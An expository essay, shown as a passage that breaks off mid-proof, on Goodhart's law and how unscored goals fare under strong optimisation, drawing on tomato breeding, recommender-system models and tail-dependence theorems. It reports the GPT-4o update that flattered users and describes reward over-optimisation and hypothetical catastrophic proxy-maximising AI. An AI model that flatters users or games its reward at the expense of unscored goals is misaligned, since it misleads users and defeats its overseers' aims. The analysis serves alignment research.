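# Tail dependence between specified and unspecified goals under strong optimization pressure

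## The question and the terms it needs

When people choose among many options by a score, the score usually covers only part of what they want. Choosing more selectively raises the scored part, but the omitted part may rise too, return to where it started, or end up worse than before. Which of these happens is a statistical question that arises in plant breeding, economics and the training of AI systems. Tomatoes are a convenient first example because breeders selected them for a long time and geneticists have since measured a quality the breeders did not select for.

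Breeders selected for what growers wanted, which was high yields, disease resistance and a long shelf life. In the words of *Comparing the Flavor Characteristics of 71 Tomato (Solanum lycopersicum) Accessions*, "breeders serve growers, not consumers". Flavour was left out partly because measuring it takes expensive instruments, skilled staff and large tasting panels, as *The dissection of tomato flavor* explains. The selection worked very well on its own terms. The fruit grew about a hundredfold over some ten thousand years of domestication and breeding, according to Ding, Fei and colleagues (2026) in *Advances in genomics-driven genetic decoding and genomic design breeding in tomato*. But *A chemical genetic roadmap to improved tomato flavor* (2017) compared 398 modern, heirloom and wild tomatoes and found significantly less of many important flavour chemicals in the modern commercial ones.

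Yield, shelf life and disease resistance are *specified* (or stated) goals here, meaning the optimiser is scored on them. Flavour is an *unspecified* (or unstated) goal because people want it but it isn't part of the score. The optimiser can be a breeder, a school system or a piece of software.

Something similar happened in AI in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well on most of the company's standard tests, and the few users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy.

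Both cases illustrate Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people start aiming at it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original point about monetary policy in 1975, writing that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone puts pressure on them "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized the best-known wording in 1997, and David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms that can cause the breakdown. The law doesn't specify whether the measure becomes merely useless or whether following it does damage, and we need some vocabulary to distinguish the two.

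### Proxy, error and pressure

The *true goal*, G, is what people really want, and the *proxy*, M, is the score that stands in for it. The *error* is M − G, so it is positive for an option that the proxy overrates. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the example of scientists, where G is being a good scientist, which nobody knows how to write down, and M is something like a citation count.

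*Correlation* measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. It equals their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. If the error is independent of the goal and has half the goal's standard deviation, the correlation between M and G is about 0.89, which most people would be happy with in a proxy. But that is the correlation across all options, and the correlation within the top 1 percent by M can be very different. El-Mhamdi and Hoang therefore study the correlation among the top fraction α of scorers as α shrinks toward zero.

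*Optimisation pressure* is how far into the top of the proxy's distribution the choice reaches. One way to set it is with a threshold, such as "the top 1 percent". Another is *best-of-N*, which means drawing N options at random and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. AI developers do this with a *reward model*, a model trained on human preferences that scores an AI system's outputs. The system writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. With N = 64, that answer comes from the top 1 percent of the score distribution nearly half the time.

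Since the far end of the distribution matters so much, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work with a single curve. Their *calibration curve* Q(u) is the expected true goal at each quantile u of the proxy score, so Q(0.99) is what to expect from an option that outscores 99 percent of the pool. The expected true goal of a best-of-N winner is then

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

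The factor N u^(N−1) weights all values of u equally at N = 1, so V is the average of the true goal. As N grows, the weight concentrates near u = 1, and the contribution of the rest of the curve to V shrinks toward zero.

Some optimisers, such as reinforcement learning, change the system that produces the answers instead of picking from a list of draws, so researchers need a measure of pressure that covers both. *KL divergence* measures how far an optimised distribution has moved from the one it started from. It is the average, under the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities. Picking at random from the top 1 percent gives a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Best-of-N gives ln N − (N−1)/N, which grows slowly. In a post on the mathematics of best-of-N, OpenAI wrote that the method needs around 60,000 draws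 to reach 10 nats, and that in settings such as summarisation its reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall.

*Over-optimisation* means pushing a proxy so far that the true goal drops while the proxy still rises. A common precaution is to give the optimiser a fixed KL budget. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ask how large that budget should be for a given amount of preference data.

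### Tails and copulas

A distribution has a *light* tail if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, and a *heavy* tail if they become rare more slowly. The normal distribution is light-tailed. Raising the threshold from two standard deviations to four shrinks the share of cases above it by a factor of about 700, and raising it from four to eight shrinks the share by a further factor of about 50 billion. The Pareto distribution, which economists use to model large fortunes, is heavy-tailed. If its exponent is 2, doubling the threshold divides the share above it by four, no matter how high the threshold already was. When errors have a much heavier tail than the goal, an extremely high score is probably due mostly to error.

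A tail describes only one quantity. Statisticians use the *copula* to study how two quantities are related. It is the part of their joint distribution that describes how their ranks match up, regardless of how each quantity is distributed on its own. For example, if a breeder ranks every plant in a field by yield and again by sweetness, the copula is the pattern in the pairs of ranks.

Two features of the copula describe the extremes. The *upper tail dependence* is the limit of the share of top-yielding plants that are also among the sweetest, as the cutoff for both groups shrinks from the top 1 percent to the top 0.1 percent and on toward zero. The *opposite-corner dependence* is the corresponding limit for the share of top-yielding plants that are among the *least* sweet, with the bottom group shrinking in the same way. Both limits are zero for independent traits.

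### Three outcomes, and too many names for them

An unstated goal can do three things as the pressure on the stated ones rises.

An unspecified goal *improves along* if it rises with the specified one. Ding and colleagues describe a probable small case in tomatoes. The enzyme Sl-LIP8 helps make aroma compounds that affect what consumers like, and a version of its gene seems to have become universal because it sits near a gene for fruit size on the chromosome. A goal that levels off above its old average also counts as improving along, since selection has raised it.

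An unspecified goal *falls back* if it returns to its average before optimisation. In the trivial case, the goal is a trait unrelated to the score, so its average never moves. In the more interesting case, the goal improves under moderate pressure and loses the gain under strong pressure.

It is *driven down* if it ends below that average. Breeders long preferred tomatoes whose unripe fruit was an even, pale green, because that colour makes it easier to judge when they are mature. *Progress on Understanding Transcriptional Regulation of Chloroplast Development in Fleshy Fruit* reports that the mutation responsible also leaves the ripe fruit with less sugar. Breeding for the preferred colour therefore also reduced sweetness.

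These outcomes describe the goal's final level, and a goal can be falling without being low. Over-optimisation begins at the peak, when the goal may be far above its starting average. If it then falls back to that average, it has lost only what it gained.

Most of the literature's own terms are variations on "Goodhart". Besides El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the main sources are *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024).

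| Name | Used by | What it means | Outcome for the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Majka and El-Mhamdi | Correlation among top scorers fades to zero, but the goal still goes to its maximum | Improves along |
| Weak | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Correlation among top scorers is near zero | Usually improves along, slowly or up to a plateau |
| Weak | Majka and El-Mhamdi | The expected goal stays short of its maximum | Any of the three |
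| Catastrophic | Kwa and colleagues | The goal returns to its unoptimised average | Falls back |
| Strong | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Correlation among top scorers is negative | Declines; may fall back or be driven down |
| Strong | Majka and El-Mhamdi | The goal goes to its minimum | Driven down |

"Strong" has two different definitions in these papers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) use it for a negative correlation among top scorers, so that still higher scores go with less of the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) follows that usage and adds that the expected goal decreases under further optimisation. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) present their "strong" as the same case, but their formal definition requires the goal to fall to its minimum. In their main example, the goal has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and it ends at 0. A goal that rises, peaks and falls back to its average is therefore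 "strong" under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's definition but only "weak" under Majka and El-Mhamdi's.

"Catastrophic" misleads in the opposite direction. Kwa and colleagues use it for a result that is "no better than not optimizing at all", which is disappointing after a lot of optimisation but is no worse than the starting point. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang do have a term for real disaster. They call it "infinite" Goodhart when the expected goal goes to minus infinity.)

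### An omitted goal is a kind of error

Researchers set up the problem in two equivalent ways. Some start with a goal that has a piece missing, where people want S + Y but the optimiser is scored only on S. Others start with a proxy that has an error, where people want G but the score is M = G + error. If G = S + Y and M = S, the error M − G is −Y. For example, a breeder's score that leaves out taste overrates a tasteless tomato.

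The translation does affect which theorems apply. Many of them assume that the error is independent of the goal. But −Y is a piece of the goal with its sign reversed, so here the error depends on the goal by construction. The covariance between the two is

Cov(error, G) = −(Var(Y) + Cov(S, Y)).

If S and Y are unrelated, this covariance equals −Var(Y), and the score tends to underrate the options that are best overall. The covariance is zero only if each extra unit of Y comes, on average, with one unit less of S. An error that consists of an omitted goal can therefore be independent only if the scored and unscored goals trade off one for one on average. Kwa and colleagues need independence for several of their theorems, but they say it "seems to be violated in practice".

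It is also easy to confuse a theorem about G with one about the unstated goal, Y. In this translation, G is the total, S + Y. If a theorem shows that G returns to its average under extreme pressure on S, then Y must fall by as much as S rises. To study Y alone, one can set G = Y. The error is then S − Y, and the theorem's conclusion holds for Y if S − Y meets the theorem's conditions.

A higher stated score can thus reduce the expected value of the omitted goal, Y, without reducing the expected total. Among options with a stated score of s, the expected total is s + E[Y | S = s], where the second term is the expected Y at that score. Raising s by one unit adds one unit directly and also changes the expected Y, so the expected total falls only where the expected Y drops by more than one unit for each unit of S.

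If S and Y are jointly normal, with equal spreads and a correlation of −0.5, each unit gained in S lowers Y by half a unit on average. As pressure rises, Y falls without limit, but the total of S and Y grows by half a unit for each unit of S. If people care three times as much about Y, its spread triples when measured in units of value. Each unit of S then lowers Y by one and a half units, and the total falls by half a unit. The tomatoes are the same in both calculations, so a grower who sells by weight and a shopper who wants flavour can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether breeding made the tomato worse.

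### Who expects what

People who expect a powerful optimiser to drive down unstated goals tend to assume that goals compete for something scarce. Tomatoes partly support this view. Ding and colleagues note that a plant's photosynthetic output is limited, so larger fruits dilute their sugars. But they also report that disabling two genes raised glucose and fructose by 30 percent without reducing size or yield, so scarcity cannot explain all of the lost sweetness. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) is more broadly pessimistic. It argues that unless a proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy will bring about catastrophe and would do better to ignore it. It also finds that an agent with limited enough ability can improve on the present state of affairs by following the proxy.

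A statistician would predict a return to the ordinary level if the errors were heavy-tailed and unrelated to the goal. The top scores would then come mostly from huge errors and carry almost no information about anything else. Kwa and colleagues analyse this situation.

People who think that good qualities share causes, or that errors are modest and well behaved, tend to be optimistic. Aouad and colleagues provide evidence for the second belief. They used a large reward model as the true goal, trained smaller models on its preferences, and found that optimising against the small models was much like picking the best of a series of normal draws using noisy comparisons. Gains slow but continue as long as the KL budget and the preference data both grow. However, the large model is itself only a score, so the experiment did not test anything it omits.

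Much of the disagreement is about how the errors are distributed at the very top. Gui and colleagues get all of these outcomes from one bounded goal by changing only the error. With independent normal errors, the goal rises to its maximum; with Laplace errors, whose tails are exactly exponential, it levels off above its average; with heavy-tailed errors, it falls back to its average. Normal errors that are largest among the bad options can drive it below its average. When errors are independent, the overall correlation between proxy and goal affects only how much pressure it takes to reach the outcome, not which outcome it is. People also disagree about whether the optimiser picks from existing options or makes new ones. If it makes new ones, data on the old options may be a poor guide.

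They may also have different amounts of pressure in mind. Suppose a proxy is faultless except among the top 1 in 10,000 of its scores. A bound derived by Gui and colleagues limits the flaw's effect on the expected result of best-of-64 to at most 0.64 percent of the goal's range. With a million draws, the winner almost certainly comes from the flawed part.

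## The case that unstated goals are driven to bad extremes

The best-known short statement of the pessimistic view is in computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that people who care about one of those variables may hate the result. He compared this to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.

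Russell argues in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* that the worry about AI requires only "competent decision making", and he lists "spontaneous malevolence" among the misconceptions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* illustrates this with a humanoid robot. If an untrained neural network controls its joints, the robot falls over and lies there. If the robot is superintelligent and pursues an arbitrary goal, it does everything it can to rearrange the world to suit that goal, which is likely to be catastrophic. According to *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), optimising an incomplete criterion can lead to a bad outcome even without deception.

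### Goodhart's Curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential early writer on AI risk, coined the term "Goodhart's Curse" for a related problem. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* introduces it with an auction. Suppose an item is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids $10 plus or minus a random error. The bids are right on average, but the winning bid is probably too high because people who err upward are more likely to win. An optimiser that picks the option with the highest proxy score has the same problem, even without looking for errors, because the proxy is most likely to exceed the true goal among high-scoring options. A more powerful optimiser searches more options and can find smaller loopholes.

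This explains why the top-scoring option will fall short of its score, but that option can still be good. The Arbital article concedes that the exact conditions for the curse "have not yet been written out in a convincing way", and it credits Scott Garrabrant with a counterexample in which the proxy and the goal are jointly normal and positively correlated. In that case, the top-scoring option probably has less of the goal than its score suggests, but still a great deal of it.

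The article's less comforting example is an AI that maximises smiles, which look like a reasonable proxy for happiness because happy people smile more than others. The world with the most smiles consists of molecule-sized smiley faces and has no happy people in it, while a world of truly happy people might contain only about 10^−30 of the possible smiles. So even if a proxy is above average wherever the goal is high, maximising the proxy can reduce the goal to zero.

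Yudkowsky also argued that leaving out a single value could be enough to cause a bad outcome. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* recounts his example of a powerful AI whose goals included every value except boredom. Such an AI might produce an endlessly repetitive future.

These examples don't identify a force that pushes the omitted good down. One such force is competition for a limited resource, which Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) described in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They studied workers who divide their attention among several tasks, some of them hard to measure. Higher pay for one task draws attention away from the others. Teachers who earn more when test scores rise may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, and factory workers on piece rates may let quality slip. A fixed wage can therefore be the best contract even when good measures of output exist.

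### A model of competing goods

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) applies the idea to AI and proves theorems about it. The paper describes the world by a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), each giving the level of one *attribute*, something people care about. People's utility U(s) rises with every attribute.

A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that rises with every attribute. The constraint works like a budget, since raising any attribute uses some of it up. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The proxy covers only some of the attributes and rises with each one it covers. The optimiser can move through feasible states in any way, as long as the proxy score approaches its highest possible value.

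Theorem 1 is that if this process settles at some state s\*, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute k is still above its floor at s\*. Lowering k by a small amount ε doesn't change the proxy score, because the proxy ignores k, but it reduces C, which leaves part of the budget unspent. Since C is continuous, the optimiser can then raise a scored attribute by a small amount δ and stay within the budget. The new state is feasible and scores higher than s\*, so the optimiser cannot settle at s\*.

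The proof doesn't depend on how much people value k. The optimizer will sacrifice any amount of an omitted attribute for any gain in the score, however small. Russell's phrase "extreme values" left the direction open, but the theorem shows that the omitted attributes go down, because they use resources that could go to the scored ones.

However, this result concerns only the omitted attributes, not overall utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal", because people may value the scored attributes enough to accept it.

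Their Theorem 2 covers overall utility. It needs a condition called *compactness*, which here means that, ignoring the floors, for any utility level u, a large enough change to the world in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u. If the condition holds, then for any u, however low, and any proxy that omits an attribute, utility ends at or below u if an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. If the condition fails, this guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

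The proof extends the earlier trick. Compactness ensures that some state has the highest proxy score among all feasible states with utility of at least u. If the floor allows it, lowering an omitted attribute a little and raising a scored one produces a state with a higher score. This new state must have utility below u, because the first state already had the highest score among those with utility of at least u. An optimiser that keeps pushing the score up must therefore also end up below u.

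*Against Proxy Optimization* (Sven Neth, 2026) gives a small example of how bad the trades become. There are two goods, x and y, limited by 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Utility is x + y, but the proxy is x alone. If y cannot go below 0, x ends at about 4.25, and so does utility. If y can go as low as −10, the optimiser gives up ten units of y for about 0.07 more of x, and utility falls to about −5.7.

### The content recommender

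Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four values. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited screen space. Well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers score the system only on revenue and engagement.

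Suppose the system starts with a simple chronological feed at (1, 1, 7, 7), where the first two numbers are the scored attributes. The squares of the four numbers already add up to 100, as they do in every row below.

| State | Scored pair | Omitted pair | Utility if the four add | Utility if the four multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 14 | 16 | 49 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 10 | 20 | 625 |
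| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 2 | 16 | 49 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |

At first the optimiser does what its designers hoped, because revenue and engagement are scarce and raising them is worth losing some diversity and well-being. Past (5, 5, 5, 5), the trades get steadily worse. In the last step, the scored pair gains 0.14 and the omitted pair loses 2.

How much this matters depends on how well one good can replace another. If utility is the sum of revenue and well-being, extra revenue makes up for most of the lost well-being, and the final state is only about 12 percent worse than the start. If utility is their product, no amount of revenue makes up for having no well-being, and utility falls to zero.

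The result depends just as much on the floors. If diversity and well-being could not fall below 1, the optimiser would stop at the third row, and people would be exactly as well off as when it started. With a floor of 5, it would stop at the second row, which is the best feasible state under either kind of utility, even though it optimises for only two of the four goods.

The sum in this example cannot fall without limit, because negative numbers have positive squares. Pushing well-being below zero would use more of the budget, so zero acts as a floor. In Neth's example, however, y uses less and less of the budget as it falls, so lowering it further always gains a little more.

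### Why the damage needs no noise

Nothing in the recommender example is random. The proxy measures revenue and engagement perfectly, so there is no measurement error, heavy-tailed or otherwise. The damage comes from where the optimised options lie.

Ordinary options usually lie well inside the feasible limit, where several goods can increase together. Fixing the bugs on a badly run website, for example, can raise both revenue and user satisfaction. At the limit, more of one good means less of another. When researchers disabled two genes in tomatoes, the fruit gained sugar without any loss of yield, so the tomatoes were evidently still inside the limit.

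The correlation between two goods can change drastically at the limit of what is feasible. Suppose x² + y² ≤ 100, and the existing options differ greatly in how much of this budget they use but only modestly in how they split it. For instance, their distance from (0, 0) might be uniform between 0 and 10, and their angle from the x-axis uniform between 30 and 60 degrees. The correlation between x and y is then about 0.83 across all the options but −0.99 among those on the limit. Someone with data on ordinary options would think x an excellent proxy for y, but an optimiser that maximises x and can reach any feasible state will choose (10, 0), where y is zero.

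But if the optimiser can only choose from the existing options, the highest x available is about 8.7, where y is 5. That is a little less than y's average of 5.6 at more moderate values of x, but well above the pool's average of 3.5, so selecting from the pool improves the unstated good. The limit is the same in both cases, but the optimiser drives the unstated good to its floor only when it is free to choose the split.

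### What happens if the assumptions fail

Theorem 1 depends on the step in which lowering an omitted attribute frees resources for the scored ones. If an attribute uses none of the shared budget, lowering it frees nothing, so optimising the score creates no pressure to change it in either direction. If the score depends on the attribute indirectly, neglecting it lowers the score. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss the care of machines, which employers find hard to measure. Workers on piece rates may abuse shared equipment, while an agent who owns the returns from the equipment may take too much care of it. The pessimistic case therefore needs evidence that the attributes compete for resources. Animal breeding records can provide this evidence for traits that draw on the same bodily resources.

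Competition alone isn't enough to cause harm, either. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. The optimiser drives x to its floor, as Theorem 1 requires, but this maximises utility because each unit of y is worth twice as much as the unit of x it displaces.

Floors that prevent harm are a more serious problem for the theory. In the example with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and a floor of 0, an optimiser that starts from (2, 2) raises utility from 4 to about 4.25. The lower bound "rescues us", as Neth puts it, by stopping the optimiser before it does damage. From (3, 3), the same floor does not prevent harm, and utility drops from 6 to about 4.25. Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a worst possible level, although a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

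Neth proposes a different condition, *Actual Balance*. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that full optimisation leaves people worse off than they started. The condition is easier to believe than compactness, and it works for utilities that have a worst level. But it comes close to assuming the conclusion, because Theorem 1 already implies that full optimisation drives the attribute to its floor, and Actual Balance adds that any such state is worse than today. Whether the condition holds is a factual question about each good, such as whether a platform with no community well-being at all could still be better than today's.

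Optimisation can also cause harm when Actual Balance fails. If utility is the sum of the recommender's four goods, a state with no well-being and 5.8 of each other good has a utility of 17.3. This is above the starting value of 16, so the condition fails. Optimisation still lowers utility to 14.1, because it drives two goods to zero instead of just one. If utility is the product of the goods, the condition holds.

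The theorems describe how the process ends, but not when. In the recommender example with added goods, the scored pair climbs from 2 to 14.1, and utility falls below its starting level only in the last 2 percent of that climb. But diversity and well-being both fall from the first step, so people who care only about those two are worse off immediately.

Stopping early can therefore protect overall utility, much as limiting the agent's ability does in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy score keeps rising after overall utility peaks and doesn't show when further trades start to reduce it.

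A score that includes every attribute people care about can still lead to a bad extreme. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines proxies that rise with each of these attributes but may weigh them differently than people do. An optimiser given such a proxy wastes nothing and ends on the limit of what is possible, or as close as it can get. But it could end almost anywhere along that limit, because for any point there, including the one people like least, some proxy of this kind leads to it. In the paper's example, a restaurant AI scored on both meals served and customer satisfaction may still sacrifice satisfaction completely.

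The proof shows that bad weightings exist, but Cross and colleagues are clear that it doesn't show they are likely. In the recommender example, the weights may have to be far off to do serious harm. If the score counts revenue and engagement twice as heavily as diversity and well-being, the system ends with revenue and engagement near 6.3 each and diversity and well-being near 3.2 each, for a sum of 19.0 out of a possible 20. If it counts them a hundred times as heavily, the sum is 14.3, nearly as low as if the designers had left diversity and well-being out. The system tolerates these errors because the limit is curved: it applies to the sum of the attributes' squares. If the limit instead required the attributes themselves to add up to 20, even the two-to-one error would drive diversity and well-being to zero.

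### Holding things still and changing the score

The simplest remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to prevent the optimiser from changing any attribute that the proxy leaves out. If the proxy scores the attributes it includes in line with how people value them, every increase in the score also increases utility.

Holding the unstated attributes fixed can be very restrictive. At (1, 1, 7, 7) the budget is already spent, so a recommender that must keep diversity and well-being at 7 cannot improve anything, even though a much better state exists. Such a system is also hard to build, since it must avoid disturbing attributes that the designers left out because they could not list or measure them.

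Another remedy is to update the proxy as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of budget spent on it, or (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ). In the recommender example, this equals 1/(2sᵢ) when utility is the sum of the attributes. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement but 0.07 for diversity and well-being. Small improvements in the score also improve utility if the score covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities and the optimiser lowers the others only as much as is needed to raise the scored ones.

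By this rule, the designers chose the right proxy but kept optimizing it for too long. Revenue and engagement were the best things to score only until all four attributes reached 5, where every sensitivity is 0.1.

Without the assumption about waste, an optimiser might wreck an omitted attribute for a negligible gain in the score, and switching the optimiser off at once is the only choice guaranteed to avoid a loss. The optimiser must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and must not prevent them from changing its score.

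Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each step, people score only the most and least sensitive attributes and hold all the others fixed. This process converges to the best feasible state if utility is concave and the constraint is convex, which roughly means that successive improvements to an attribute add less and less utility but don't take fewer resources.

Neth objects that people would need to measure every attribute, and its effect on utility, to do this. If they could, they would hardly need a proxy. He suggests a more modest rule, which is to optimise the best available proxy, stop when things seem to be getting worse, and then look for a better one. People would only need to know whether life is improving, not by how much or why. Even that is hard to tell when harm arrives late or something unrelated, such as a natural disaster, is making things worse at the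 same time.

Some proposals build the restraint into the optimiser. Cross and colleagues recommend work on *quantilizers*, which choose from a top fraction of the options instead of always taking the best one. The Arbital article favours research on "mild optimization" for similar reasons, but warns that a strong optimiser may find loopholes in an imperfect definition of "mild".

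## The case that unstated goals fall back to their ordinary level

Strong selection can erase all the gains that weaker selection produced for an unstated goal, even when that goal doesn't trade off against anything. High scores usually depend partly on luck or mistakes, and the very highest may come almost entirely from them. Choosing the options with those scores neither helps nor harms the unstated goal, so it returns to its ordinary level.

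### Why the top scorer is rarely the best

A mild version of this happens with almost any two correlated traits. A fast serve helps a tennis player win, yet the players with the fastest serves on record were not the best of their time. Lewis (2014) discusses such cases in *Why the tails come apart*. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* adds an example in which a couple of people have a stronger grip than the person with the strongest arm.

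Hidden trade-offs may explain some of these cases. For instance, extremely tall basketball players might be less agile. Lewis guesses that such trade-offs are common but doubts that they explain every example, and offers a more general explanation based on geometry.

If two positively correlated traits are normally distributed and plotted against each other in standard deviations from the average, the points form a tilted ellipse. The first trait peaks at the ellipse's rightmost point and the second at its highest point, and because the ellipse is rounded, these are different points. If the correlation is 0.9, the second trait is at 90 percent of its maximum where the first trait peaks.

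Lewis also gives a numerical example in which wealth is the sum of two independent and equally important traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. Ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, and about 500 are 3 above. The ten are richer on average, but the richest person is probably among the 500, because a larger group has more chances to include someone exceptionally conscientious. The most conscientious of the 500 is typically about 3 standard deviations above average in that trait, for a total of 6, while the most conscientious of the ten is only about 1.5 above, for a total of 5.5.

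It still makes sense to choose top scorers. Someone who wants to pick a rich person and knows only how intelligent these people are should pick one of the ten. Lewis makes the same point about charities, saying that the one with the highest estimate is probably not the best, but nobody knows which of the others is better. In the ellipse picture, the expected value of the second trait keeps rising with the first, but more slowly.

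### One enormous error

The ellipse comes from the normal distribution. When two independent quantities have an extremely large total, both are usually large if they are normally distributed, but only one is if they are heavy-tailed. If both are standard normal and the total is 10, a split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as 10 and 0. If both follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2 and a minimum of 1, and the total is 100, a split of 99 and 1 is about 16,000 times as likely as 50 and 50.

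A proxy score is the sum M = G + X, where G is the goal and X is the error. According to the 2023 post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, if the goal and the error have equally heavy tails, an extreme score is as likely to be almost all goal as almost all error. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier, an extreme score is nearly always due to error.

In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, goal values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, so the advantage of a better goal value fades at higher scores. Suppose doubling a threshold divides the share of errors above it by eight. To score at least 2, an option with a goal value of 1 needs an error of at least 1, and an option with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 2. The first option is therefore eight times as likely to reach that score. To score at least 101, the two options need errors of at least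 100 and 101, which are almost equally likely.

| Score required | Chance for the best option, relative to the worst | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 times | 0.67 |
| 11 | 1.33 times | 0.52 |
| 101 | 1.03 times | 0.502 |

If errors are usually small, moderate selection works as intended and brings the goal's expected value close to 1. Stronger selection then moves it back towards the goal's average of 0.5.

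The goal cannot fall below its ordinary level if errors are independent of it. An option with more of the goal needs a smaller error to reach any given score, so it is at least as likely to reach that score as an option with less. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* leaves the proof as an exercise and concludes that, under independence, optimising a proxy is never worse than choosing at random.

### A negative correlation among the winners

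As the goal declines from its peak, its correlation with the score among top scorers turns negative. This happens because power-law errors above a threshold exceed it, on average, by an amount proportional to the threshold. For the error in the table, the average excess is half the threshold. Among options that score at least 2, those with a goal of 1 need an error of at least 1 and exceed that by 0.5 on average, so their average score is 2.5. Those with a goal of 0 need an error of at least 2 and exceed that by 1 on average, so their average score is 3. The worst options rarely reach a score of 2, but those that do have the highest average scores.

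El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this correlation can fall to about −1/2. This happens if the errors are small overall, their density falls roughly as the inverse fourth power of their size, and the selected fraction is about as small as the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. The correlation can fall to about −0.41 if the power is 3.5, and to about −0.33 if it is 5. Under still stricter selection, the correlation returns to zero.

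The winners can all be excellent even when the correlation among them is −1/2, because the correlation describes only how they differ from one another. If the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the goal's, the goal's expected value at that point is still above 0.99.

### How selective one can afford to be

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from these results. People should not select a smaller fraction of the options than

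α = √(1/ρ² − 1),

where ρ is the overall correlation between the proxy and the goal. For independent errors, this expression is the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. By their figures, a correlation of 0.9 permits selecting about the top 49 percent (the formula gives 48), and a correlation of 0.99 permits the top 14 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

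The rule assumes that errors are independent of the goal and have a much heavier tail than the goal does. If the errors were normal, a correlation of 0.99 would allow selecting roughly the top 2 in 100 billion. The goal's tail also matters. In one of the paper's examples, the goal and the error both follow power laws, and the error has the heavier tail. The harm begins at around the top 1 in 4 million, but the rule would have set the limit at 1 in 256.

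Even for a bounded goal and power-law errors, the rule can be far too cautious, because it ignores constant factors. Suppose the goal is uniform between 0 and 1, the error has the same tail as in the table, and the correlation is 0.9. Selecting the rule's recommended fraction, the top 49 percent, gives an expected goal of about 0.74. The best choice is about the top 12 percent, which gives 0.89, and even the top 1 percent gives 0.77. Losses become serious under much stronger selection, with the top 1 in 10,000 giving 0.57.

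### The general theorem

Kwa and colleagues prove that the goal returns to its average for a much wider range of distributions. Their Theorem 5 has four conditions:

- The goal G and the error X are independent.
- G has a finite mean.
- X is *subexponential*. This is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and means that the sum of two independent errors is twice as likely as a single one to exceed a very high threshold. In other words, the sum gets there because one of the two does so alone.
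- The goal's tail is sufficiently lighter than the error's. For some power p greater than 1, the ratio t^p · P(G > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

The conclusion is that E[G | M ≥ t] approaches E[G] as the threshold t rises.

If both tails are power laws, the last condition requires the goal's exponent to exceed the error's by more than 1, so a slightly lighter goal tail is not enough. For example, if the goal's exponent is 3.5 and the error's is 3, then among options that score above t, the share with a goal value of about t or more is roughly 1/√t, which approaches zero as t grows. Those few options still add about √t to the average goal value, so the expected goal value grows without limit even though almost every option above t has an ordinary goal value and a huge error.

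The proof looks at how selection changes the mix of options. Compared with an option whose goal is zero, an option with goal v is

Q(v) = P(X > t − v) / P(X > t)

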